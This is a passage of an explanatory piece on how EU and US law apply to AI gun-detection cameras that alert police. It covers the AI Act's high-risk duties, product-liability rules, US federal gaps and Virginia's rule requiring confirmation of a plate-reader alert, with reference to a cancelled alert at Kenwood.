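The Act is less clear about gun-detecting cameras. Its list of high-risk police systems doesn't name them and mostly covers software that assesses people or evidence. But the Act separately lists software used to dispatch emergency services or decide their priority. A camera system that sends police directly would probably fall under that heading, while one that alerts only a school's security office might not.

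Under the EU AI Act, companies that sell high-risk systems must state how accurate the systems are and design them so that people can oversee them. The Act says overseers need to understand automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign trained people to oversee them and keep logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027.

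The Act doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. A separate EU directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by police after a false alert would have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The company also couldn't pay less by showing that someone else's mistake had contributed. In a case like Kenwood, this would weaken the argument that school staff were to blame, though the directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised.

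The United States has no comparable federal law on AI alerts to police. A 2025 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI and keep it under human oversight, but it doesn't bind the local police who answer most school alerts. The proposed AI Civil Rights Act would make private companies assess the civil-rights risks of their systems, but schools and police would need separate rules.

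Since July 2025, Virginia has barred officers from stopping a car on a plate-reader alert alone. They must first confirm that the plate or vehicle matches the record, or have an independent reason for the stop. A similar law for gun alerts could require officers or dispatchers to check whether an alert is still active before anyone acts on it, a step that would have revealed the cancellation at Kenwood.
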